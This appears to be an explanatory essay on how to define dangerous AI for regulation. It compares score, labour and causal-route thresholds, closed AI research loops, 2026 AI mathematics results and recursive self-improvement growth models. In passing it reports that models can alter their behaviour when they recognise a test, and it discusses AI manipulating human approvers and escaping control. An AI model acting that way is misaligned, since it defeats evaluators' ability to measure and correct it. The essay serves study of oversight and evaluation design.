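# Defining dangerous AI by its causal route to world impact rather than by task scores

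## What a definition of dangerous AI is for

Most plans for restricting dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on a line that separates them from the rest. Developers use such a line to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards, and governments use it to decide which companies have to report, test or stop. There is no agreed line. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published thresholds that trigger measures such as tighter security or a pause in deployment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the definitions of these thresholds as largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no consensus on which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of human control, or on what level of any one ability is too high.

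### Three kinds of definition

Under a causal-route definition, an AI is dangerous if it can complete a stated chain of steps leading to large effects on the world. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of an AI that can advise a person with a college education, but no deep expertise, so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The chain runs from the advice, through the person's laboratory work, to the release. Another chain runs through AI research, when an AI keeps finding and investigating problems with no human choosing the next step.

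A score-based definition counts an AI as dangerous if it exceeds a threshold on a test, an index of tests or a training measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a scheme that splits human intelligence into ten domains, such as memory and reasoning, tests a model in each and combines the results into a single percentage. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A rule could forbid any model that scores above, say, 90 percent.

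A labour-based definition sets its threshold by the share or value of human work an AI can do. The best-known version is in OpenAI's charter, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The scores usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It often serves as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what people care about. For instance, marks on a multiple-choice biology exam can stand in for the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon. Proxies become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that developers may come to train for the benchmark and neglect the ability it is meant to measure.

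A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists such thresholds among the elements that twelve companies' policies share. A trigger is an observable condition that activates a stated duty or restriction. The two differ whenever nobody can observe the ability directly. For example, a company might set its capability threshold at "can guide a novice to a working weapon" and its trigger at "novices using the model complete a harmless laboratory exercise of similar difficulty".

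### Two imagined systems

The definition of dangerous AI can determine which of two systems a regulator worries about. Suppose a company has built two systems, Solver and Rover. Solver gets the top mark on every benchmark, but it works only on problems that people give it and stops after finishing each one. Rover gets modest marks, but it picks its own research questions, drops the unproductive ones, and uses what it has learned to pick the next.

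Suppose also that Solver can do only 40 percent of paid work by value, because much of the rest is deciding what needs doing, and that Rover can do 10 percent. All the figures are invented.

| Definition | Where the line is | Solver | Rover | Which counts as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 90 out of 100 on an index of tests | 98 | 62 | Solver |
| Labour-based | Half of all paid work, by value | 40 percent | 10 percent | Neither |
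| Causal-route | Repeated rounds of AI research with no human choosing the next step | Stops after one round | Continues | Rover |

The verdict depends on where the threshold is set, and at 30 percent of paid work Solver would meet the labour-based definition as well. The causal-route verdict depends even more on which route the definition names. If it names Karnofsky's weapon route, the order reverses, because a person with bad intentions supplies the problem and Solver's better answers make success more likely. This is a weakness of causal-route definitions, because a regulator has to list the routes in advance, and a broad test score might have caught a system whose route nobody had thought of.

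Recent agents somewhat resemble Solver. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at starting over when an approach had plainly failed. Salvaggio's explanation is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that benchmarks favour such problems too. The experiment dates from the summer of 2026 and later models may do better, but it illustrates how an agent can score highly on benchmarks and still be poor at directing its own research.

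### From Good's machine to von Wendt's red lines

Combining a comparison with humans and a route to large effects is an old idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then added a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The passage, which Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes at length, includes the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he did not propose prohibiting it.

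The mechanism in Good's argument requires only one of the abilities in his definition, the ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed every engineer at design but was very bad at law, poetry and chess could start the same chain of events, yet Good's definition would not cover it.

In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, Karl von Wendt (2022) asked what a global law against building "dangerous AI" should say. He gave three reasons to reject the idea, suggested by terms such as AGI, that danger begins once a machine can solve problems in general at least as well as a person. First, it encourages people to think that dangerous AI cannot arrive before science fully understands the human brain. Second, it overlooks narrow systems, such as one with superhuman strategy and persuasion that could manipulate people into a nuclear war but could not recognise images or control a robot. Third,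 a machine that reached human level at general problem-solving would already far exceed humans in memory, speed and access to data, so people using this threshold would recognise the danger late.

The nuclear war example is an argument about a causal route. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk* describes the route in general terms. The AI compares the current world with the state it aims for, makes a plan, acts, measures the result and adapts the plan. It needs only enough skill to beat its human opponents in the situation at hand.

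For his own criteria, however, von Wendt turned to properties of the system. He proposed seven that might make an AI more dangerous:

- broadness, or the range of domains in which it is capable;
- complexity, for example the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a neural network;
- opaqueness, or how hard people find it to understand the system;
- the scope and precision of its world model, meaning its knowledge of the real world;
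- strategic awareness, the degree to which it recognises itself as part of its environment and as necessary to its own plans;
- lack of stability, since a system that keeps learning is harder to predict than one whose training is over;
- computing power, including speed, which leaves people less time to correct a decision.

He set no levels for any of them and said that nobody yet knew how they interact. The list would also be awkward to use in a law. Parameters and computing power are easy to count, but a large weather model has plenty of both. Strategic awareness is much more relevant to danger but much harder to measure.

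Von Wendt deliberately left out connection to the outside world, such as internet access, sensors or robots. He argued that an AI that would be dangerous with such access is also dangerous without it, because someone could add the access later without changing the system. He compared this to dynamite, which is dangerous even with no match nearby. A commenter, Remmelt, objected that dynamite is explosive from the moment it is made, whereas a learning system may acquire its most dangerous abilities through rich contact with the world during training. On this view, red lines should stop such a system from coming into existence. Von Wendt replied that he had not meant the analogy as a model of AI, but he held to his point about access.

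The two points are compatible because von Wendt was classifying a finished system and Remmelt was asking how such a system comes about. Remmelt's version would give a regulator something to observe earlier, when a developer connects a learning system to more channels and machines. Von Wendt's version matters for testing because, if a short program that picks problems could turn Solver into Rover, anyone who tests Solver without that program will underestimate it.

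### Warning, evaluation and trigger

A correct definition of dangerous AI can still be of little use to a company or government that has to act on it. Three questions help show whether a definition is usable.

The warning question is whether any observable sign appears early enough for people to respond before the harm it warns of. The time between the sign and the harm is called the lead time. Suppose a test result appears nine months before the first serious harm, and the response takes twelve months: two to confirm the result, four for the company and its regulator to agree on a plan, and six to build security that can stop thieves from copying the model. The sign was accurate, but the security is ready three months too late to prevent the harm.

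The regulator can fix this by adding an early-warning threshold, a lower line that a system crosses more than twelve months before the harm. Alternatively, the company can build the security in advance, which cuts the response time to six months and leaves three months to spare. Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments (if a model has a given ability, then given safeguards must be in place) for safeguards that need this kind of preparation.

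Gaps between tests use up lead time too. If a company tests its models every four months, a sign that appears the day after one test can go unseen until the next. With lead time *L*, testing interval *T* and response time *R*, the condition in the worst case is

*L* − *T* > *R*.

A sign that appears fourteen months before the harm then leaves only ten months for a response that takes twelve. Faster progress also shortens *L*. If development doubles in speed, a fourteen-month gap becomes seven. This causes problems for anyone who relies on yearly reviews. Sarma and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates within the year because abilities had advanced too fast for its annual cycle.

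Where people look for the sign also matters. An ability first exists inside the company that developed it, then reaches widely used products, and only later shows up in figures on jobs or productivity. Sarma and colleagues separate these stages and conclude that security measures should be tied to the first, since a dangerous ability can have consequences before wide deployment. Employment statistics may come too late to help protect a model from theft, even if they give ample notice for education policy.

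Evaluators need to know whether a safe test can give a clear answer. For the weapon route, the decisive experiment would be to give novices basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky suggests laboratory tasks that are similarly difficult but use a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. He uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test that people could in principle run and use for important decisions.

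Easier tests are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. A model that fails a biology quiz probably cannot guide a novice to a weapon, but one that passes may not be able to either. Even a model that passes the limit eval may perform differently outside the laboratory, but Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility of the dangerous ability and act on it. This reasoning assumes that models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, but they can alter their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about the report's second edition.

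The trigger question is whether an outsider can verify the condition, whether the condition is hard to game, and whether a definite duty follows from it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, that partly concerned red lines for automated AI research. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that motivated it. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare". A third worried about timing, since a line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would miss the point when it was needed. Some preferred mandatory reporting to fixed lines. The sample was small and not random (182 researchers received invitations), so the interviews are better evidence of the difficulties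 than of how many experts hold each view.

Computing power illustrates the trade-off, since it is comparatively easy to observe but only loosely tied to what a model can do. Abilities are more closely tied to the danger, but the developer usually runs the tests and also bears the consequences of the results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, partly on the ground that the old version had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Such a declaration would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

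Karnofsky, who helped devise this type of policy and is married to Anthropic's president, describes a more modest aim in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company that has publicly said an AI ability requires a particular safeguard should work hard to have that safeguard ready, if only because falling short would be embarrassing. That pressure can speed up preparation without outside enforcement, but it is much weaker when the company itself decides whether the condition has been met.

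## The closed research loop

Rover, the imagined system that picks its own research questions, fits a definition Thane Ruthenis gave in late 2023. Ruthenis writes on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* concerned large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting text. He thought LLMs were "basically safe" and would stay so at a thousand times their size, but would never invent whole new fields of science on their own. He attributed both the safety and the limitation to LLMs' inability to search, as humans can, for actions that bring about a distant goal. He thought any change that gave them this ability would let them do original science and also plot against people.

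A commenter replied that Google DeepMind had just used AI to discover 2.2 million new crystals, and asked whether Ruthenis would dismiss this as not autonomous enough. He would, because people had built the system and would decide what to do with the crystals. He was worried about an AI that could run a whole research loop by itself:

1. It runs into a problem that it does not know how to solve.
2. It works out what it needs to learn.
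3. It designs a research procedure for learning that.
4. It carries out the procedure.
5. It applies the findings and continues until it meets the next problem.

Suppose an AI has to write software that schedules ships in a harbour. It finds that no known method handles tides and crane breakdowns together, and realises it needs a formula for how delays spread. It plans a proof and some simulations, carries them out and builds the result into the software. The new method turns out to be too slow for a large harbour, so the AI starts another round of research. If it instead waited for an engineer to notice the problem and ask for something faster, the loop would still be open.

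### Why closing the loop would matter

Once the loop is closed, the AI no longer waits for a person to understand its findings and choose its next target, so research as a whole moves at the AI's speed. Ruthenis argued that people could then lose control of the process, especially if the AI was doing AI research. As long as a person chooses each step, that person limits how fast the research can go, and Ruthenis saw no risk of human extinction from such a system.

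How much the bottleneck slows things depends on the person's share of the time. Suppose the AI's part of one round takes *a* days and the human part takes *h* days. If the AI becomes *k* times faster, the round speeds up by a factor of

(*a* + *h*) / (*a*/*k* + *h*),

which can never exceed (*a* + *h*)/*h*. With ten days of AI work and two days of human work, a hundredfold faster AI cuts the round from 12 days to 2.1, a factor of 5.7, and no further improvement in the AI can push the factor past 6. But if the person needs only one hour for every ten days of AI work, the same AI speeds up the round about 71 times. Someone who glances at the results and approves the next step slows research very little.

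Laboratory work enters the formula in the same way as human time, since a faster AI does not make cells grow faster. This matters for a dispute Ruthenis had in another discussion. His critic accepted that an AI able to build new concepts on its own earlier ones would create a feedback loop, but asked why it would be so much stronger than the existing loop, in which AI helps human researchers build better AI. Ruthenis replied that existing data may already be enough to answer many open questions. He cited AI programs that predict how proteins fold, which beat the best hand-designed methods. If he is right, an AI could make long runs of progress without new experiments. Closing the loop would speed up progress much less where new experiments are needed.

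### Credit for a discovery

Ruthenis used a thought experiment to show why a discovery that people make with an AI may be poor evidence about the AI. In it, a program generates random text, and trillions of human minds running on computers each press "rerun" a million times a second. They publish only the outputs that contain important mathematical proofs. This system would eventually make discoveries, but the credit would belong to the people who picked out the good results. Ruthenis held that discoveries with LLMs were broadly similar. An LLM needs far fewer tries than a random generator because it guesses far better, but a human still chooses the problem and decides which result to keep.

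The number of tries matters more than he allowed. If a proof is 1,000 characters long and the program picks each character at random from 100 symbols, it produces that proof on average once in 10²⁰⁰⁰ tries. An LLM that produces the proof once in a thousand tries has done nearly all the work of narrowing down the possibilities, and people only have to pick one text from a thousand. They may not even have to do that, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. But the thought experiment still applies to choosing which theorem to prove.

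### The test that would change his mind

When asked what evidence would change his mind, Ruthenis described a test that starts with an ordinary job, such as writing a piece of analytical software. During the job, the AI runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It has to notice this without making up a solution or using a known method that doesn't fit. It then derives the missing theory, splitting off sub-problems and solving them as they arise. Ideally, it also designs experiments or other strict checks to catch its own mistakes. The result should be layers of new concepts that build on one another and all contribute to the software. Neither the theory nor the software has to be perfect, but the software should work about as well as a human programmer's.

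He worried that some AI might meet the wording of the test but miss its point. It might succeed in one odd niche, or apply existing mathematics to a new field and present that as new mathematics. So he added that isolated successes would not count. AIs should do this kind of thing often, with little human tailoring, about as easily as GPT-4 could write a graduate-level essay. They could fail in some fields, but those should be exceptions.

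Even then, the result would count against his theory only if the AI resembled the LLMs of the time and had kept their safety. The theory says no AI can have both the ability and the safety, so he was asking for a counterexample. Another commenter described a possible one, in which LLM agents replace human researchers entirely. The computation behind any single word would be too weak for plotting, so the agents would do all their serious planning in written reasoning, which people could read. The commenter gave this about a 15 percent chance, and another thought it much more likely. A third welcomed the idea but said developers were not on course to make written reasoning a reliable record of what a model is doing.

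A definition of dangerous AI needs only the research half of the test, but commenters criticized that half too. One said that very few people could do what Ruthenis described without help. If humans are the proof that general intelligence is possible, the commenter argued, some everyday human ability ought to reveal it, and a test could look for that ability. Ruthenis agreed in principle, but the examples he had in mind, such as how people navigate unfamiliar environments, were hard to verify. The objection is a good one if the test is meant to identify general intelligence. It matters less for identifying danger, because the threshold for danger can reasonably be higher than what most people can do.

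A more serious problem is that by the time AIs pass the test routinely and in most fields, some developer will probably have had a closed loop for a while. As another commenter noted, small successes tend to come before large ones, and companies have solutions in private before they publish them. A regulator who wanted an early-warning threshold could drop the "routinely" and "in most fields" conditions and count the first clear success in a single field.

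### People with powerful tools

Ruthenis's definition leaves out dangers in which people stay in charge. One commenter suggested that humans with advanced AI tools could together become as hard to oppose as a superintelligence. Ruthenis shared some of this worry, and said that scaled-up LLMs might allow cheap total surveillance. But he called it a different threat that deserved its own analysis.

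The same commenter argued that AI could transform the world without replacing the most skilled researchers. He said that every ten AI researchers depend on many people they never see, such as technicians, factory workers and miners. In his example, the researchers and these workers total 1,000 people. AI replaces one of the ten researchers and 90 percent of the other 990 workers, which he said leaves 109 people. The correct figure is 108, made up of nine researchers and 99 other workers. He seems to have counted the replaced researcher.

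The slip is harmless, but the example assumes, without saying so, that enough of the workers could do research. The project now needs about a ninth of its former workforce, so the original 1,000 people could run 9.3 such projects if 83 of them could work as researchers. If only the original ten can do that work, they can run 1.1 projects. Someone else in the thread made the similar point that as automation spreads, the people who are hardest to replace set the pace of AI progress.

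The first commenter answered that automating the lower 90 to 99 percent of industrial tasks would still allow ten to a hundred times today's output of everything, including computer hardware for AI research. That follows if the remaining workers are the only limit on output, since each would then support ten to a hundred times as much production. Ruthenis did not dispute the claim, but said he was concerned about AI killing everyone, not about transformations of society in general. Anyone preparing for mass unemployment or a sudden shift in military production would need a different definition.

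### All the sciences, or a billion-dollar company

Rob Bensinger set a similar threshold for a different reason. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, he used the term "STEM-level AGI" because some definitions of AGI might already have covered GPT-4. A companion piece, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, defines it as AI that has the basic mental abilities to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. Such an AI might still be bad at physics, as many clever people are, because it had never studied the subject.

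Bensinger gave two examples of abilities he expected to arrive only with STEM-level AGI, if ever: reliably performing open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, and matching a capable scientist across all the work of one hard science. He accepted that a narrow system could do either in principle, but thought developers would find a general reasoner first. He also thought a single mind capable in all the sciences would be much more powerful than the sum of its abilities in each.

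Bensinger argued that the danger lies in the plans such an AI would produce. If someone picked a plan at random from all those that would succeed in a very hard task, such as simulating a human brain at high speed, he expected that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most successful plans gather resources and remove threats, and humans are both a threat and a resource. One reader objected that people have carried out many ambitious plans without killing everyone, and that the builders of the first nuclear weapon checked beforehand that it would not ignite the atmosphere. This reader thought AI science becomes dangerous when a machine plans the research and runs it in an automated laboratory with no reviews.

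The reader's view is close to Ruthenis's, but Bensinger had reasons to doubt that people in the loop would help much. Someone can pass messages between parts of a system without understanding what they mean together. Someone who does physical work for an AI may be just carrying out its instructions, and the AI could manipulate them into a step that they would reject on reflection. This is a strong objection to any rule that merely requires a human to approve each step, but a weaker one to Ruthenis's bottleneck, which needs a person who understands the findings well enough to choose the next question. Such a person would be slower than one who only approves steps.

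Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, uses an example from business. He wrote that existing AIs were nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human intervention. The AGI he has in mind could do that and also invent new science and technology. It differs from existing AIs in how it learns. Developers need a large project lasting years to get an AI to drive a car, whereas a person needs some hours of practice. Byrnes imagines a single AGI design whose copies learn any job in the economy as people do. When a reader took this to be recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces more capable AI), Byrnes disagreed and compared it to a new employee learning on the job.

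Neither definition gives regulators much warning. Bensinger dated the invention of STEM-level AGI to when a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working system within a year, and he thought humanity would probably destroy itself within five years of that point, perhaps within months. Regulators may not know when this happens, because the developer makes the judgement internally. A billion dollars of revenue is easy to verify, but a company could have the ability to earn it years before it does. Byrnes suspects that human-level AGI may need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training. If he is right, rules that apply only to large data centres would miss it.

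### Inner workings or abilities

Ruthenis's test measures what an AI can do, but he defines AGI by how it works inside. In a later exchange, a commenter called niplav asked why. Ruthenis thought an AI might imitate general intelligence very well in familiar conditions and fail badly elsewhere. He compared this to a Taylor polynomial, a simpler formula that closely matches a function near one point but can be far off elsewhere. For example, the polynomial *x* − *x*³/6 approximates sin *x* near zero. At *x* = 0.5 it gives 0.4792 and the true value is 0.4794, but at *x* = 4 it gives −6.67 and the true value is −0.76.

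He listed several ways such an imitation might differ from a real general intelligence. It might need far more computing power, or show genius in some fields and less ability than a toddler in others. It might be unable to open up new fields without a real one to guide it. It might even stay coherent for a thousand years, long enough to plot the end of humanity, but break down over a million years.

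The distinction also affects forecasts. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Ruthenis thought that growth in this length would probably accelerate if current AIs were acquiring the same general skills as people, and might stay on its existing trend if they were only imitations. People can observe which happens, although an accelerating trend could have other causes.

However, Ruthenis conceded that these differences may not matter for whether an AI can kill everyone, since he did not know whether it would need to innovate to do so. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 claim that there was no extinction risk without a fully closed loop. If an AI can cause extinction with existing science, a closed loop may be enough for danger but is not required, and a rule that covered only systems with a closed loop would miss some lethal ones.

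niplav preferred to start from abilities. Any software that could cause human extinction despite human resistance would count as AGI, though other software might count too. The discussion then turned up a counterexample, a simple flight program that steers an asteroid into the Earth. It could meet the condition, and nobody would call it intelligent. niplav accepted the point. For a law about dangerous AI the asteroid program is no embarrassment, since a regulator would want to catch it whatever its inner workings. A reply from another commenter suggests a further reason not to rest a legal line on them: an imitation of general intelligence might be able to build the real thing.

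### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and the companies involved described in some detail who did what. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

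People chose the problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents surprised staff by solving a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.

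They kept intervening after that. They introduced a newer version of the model partway through and encouraged different groups to explore different approaches. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the method drew heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that has a singularity. Their solution needed a non-smooth outside force, so it did not meet the terms of the prize. The agents appear to have removed that last obstacle. Shortly before, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had removed it for the Euler equations, with much help from AI.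 Whether OpenAI's system benefited from their work is in dispute, and OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it.

People supplied the problem and repeatedly decided where the effort should go next, so the loop was not closed. Yet their decisions and the agents' work all fitted into 88 hours. This should worry anyone who counts on the need for human decisions to keep research at a human pace.

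A month earlier, Anthropic had obtained a result with even less human steering. As Anthropic describes it, an employee who was not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of a certain function govern the distribution of the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the relevant ones lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It proved that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 percent, but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Its agents searched for counterexamples and went through 54 papers to check that the result was new.

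Claude chose its own mathematical approach and arrived at a theorem that nobody had asked for, which resembles the middle of Ruthenis's loop. The employee mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". A short program could send the same messages, so the employee hardly seems to have been choosing the next step. Evaluators could test for closure by replacing every human message during a project with an automatic "continue" and seeing whether the research still advances. A rule based on this test would be harder to evade than a requirement to keep a person in the loop, which a company could meet by paying someone to press a button.

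Anthropic reported a longer run in which a team of Claude agents worked for eleven days to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents split a very large task into parts and checked one another's work, as Ruthenis's test requires. However, mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents knew that a proof existed.

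In November, Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code. No human has read it through, and nobody can yet tell whether it contains the layers of new concepts that Ruthenis asked for. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

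If the proof was such a signal, it came with little warning. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Ruthenis did not expect LLMs to stay on target while choosing new research topics or to integrate their findings properly. In mathematics, AI agents have now stayed on target for days and combined the work of thousands of copies. Williams notes that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, so success in mathematics is no longer isolated. But Ruthenis's condition that most fields be covered is far from met, and Williams says the ability may not extend much beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. In the experiment with unpublished NeurIPS papers that Salvaggio described,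 agents were still poor at choosing hypotheses. None of the mathematical results shows an AI choosing a major problem for itself, solving it and moving on to another with no human prompt.

### Models that stop in the past

Anthropic says Claude reached the zeta-function result by combining two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000. It is also unclear whether this was a discovery or whether all of it was already in the published literature, in pieces. One way to investigate this is to train a model only on knowledge up to some past date and see whether it can make discoveries that people made later.

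Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known version. In The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he describes training an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and checking whether it can derive something like general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI".

Ruthenis had considered tests of this kind and saw a dilemma in choosing the dates. If the gap between them is short, most of the thinking behind each discovery may already be in the training data. For example, a discovery might need one idea from physics and another from advanced biology. Few people know both, so a biologist might have to work out the physics from scratch, but an LLM that has read everything can combine the two. If the gap is long, say from 1940 to 2020, combining known ideas will not be enough, but most people would fail too. Only a genius-level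 AI would pass, and Ruthenis considered such an AI an extinction threat already. He accepted that some gap between these extremes might work, but doubted that anyone could identify it.

Hassabis's version has both problems to some degree. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could have read it. The remaining step is still so hard that a model would pass the test far too late for the result to serve as a warning. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current AI can't take this step because it has no mechanism for inventing new explanations when observations are scarce, as they were for general relativity. He grants that AI is good at finding patterns in data and is rapidly mastering formal proof.

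A cutoff is also hard to enforce. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its model and other historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how well each model predicted a description of an event and whether it could answer a question about it. Predictions began to get worse around the cutoff date and were worse overall for later events, as they should be. But a correct answer about a later event is a sign of leakage, and even a correct answer about an earlier one might come from a modern account that had slipped into the training text. Such a test can show that leakage is limited overall, but it can't rule out a single passage about relativity, which could be enough to spoil Hassabis's experiment.

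Hiding the names in a problem does not solve this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM had to say which of two candidate theories reinterpreted an existing one. It was right 87 percent of the time with the original names and 48 percent of the time when the researchers had replaced them, which is no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because one of the theory's formulas is recognisable from the algebra alone. The model was small by current standards, and a larger one would probably be better at recognising theories without their names.

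A simpler method is to compare a model's results on papers from before and after its training cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with 30 papers and found that agents did worse on the newer ones. In June, it concluded that AI agents could not yet advance the frontier of science on their own. By November, AI had settled two Millennium problems whose answers were not in any training data, though people chose the problems.

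*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found that models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Earlier theoretical work had linked the same share to hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods. A cutoff test therefore has to count a model's wrong theories as well as its right ones, or a model that makes many guesses could pass by luck.

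Ruthenis's critic suggested removing a single field from modern training data, such as complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. Testers would give the AI the problems that led people to create the field and see whether it reinvented it. The AI would still have the rest of modern knowledge, so a failure would be harder to blame on a shortage of old text. However, traces of the missing field would survive in neighbouring subjects. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws, which avoid this leakage because no book describes them.

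In both designs the testers choose the problem, so an AI could pass without being able to find one. To test the whole loop, they could give an AI an engineering job, such as building a reliable bridge, in an artificial world where the job is impossible without knowing a law that nobody has mentioned. The AI would have to notice for itself that something was missing.

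## AI that speeds up AI research

An AI could carry out the full cycle of research in any field, but inventing a better battery, for example, would not make it better at inventing batteries. If it instead finds a better way to train AI, its developer can use the method on the next model, which may then find further improvements sooner. Good's "intelligence explosion" depends on this feedback.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, which it expects to suit present AI systems and to be easier to assess. The company also argues that faster AI research could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly. This partly answers the complaint that a regulator has to list every dangerous route in advance, because faster AI research gives some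 warning about routes that nobody has listed.

A developer can get part of the effect without fully automating AI research. Solver, the imagined system that works only on problems people give it, would still speed up AI research if staff gave it the right problems. The important questions then are how much faster progress becomes and whether that speedup leads to further speedups.

### When progress feeds on itself

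A simple model shows when it would. Let *R* be all the AI research done so far and *A* the capability of AI, and suppose that

*A* = *R*^*r*.

The exponent *r* measures how well research pays off. If *r* is 2, doubling the total amount of research makes AI four times as capable. If *r* is one half, it makes AI only 41 percent more capable. Now suppose that AI does the research, so that *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*. Since *R* = *A*^(1/*r*), a little calculus gives

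d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(2 − 1/*r*).

When *r* is 1, the exponent on the right is 1 and capability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. When *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Each doubling of *A* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one, but AI now does research twice as fast, so the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

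| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Doubling times if the first is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6 |

When *r* is 2, the doubling times add up to at most 41 months, however many doublings there are. Capability would be infinite by then, which is impossible, so the model must fail earlier. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this pattern hyperbolic growth in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They say frictions in finite natural systems usually slow such growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when those frictions would set in for automated AI research.

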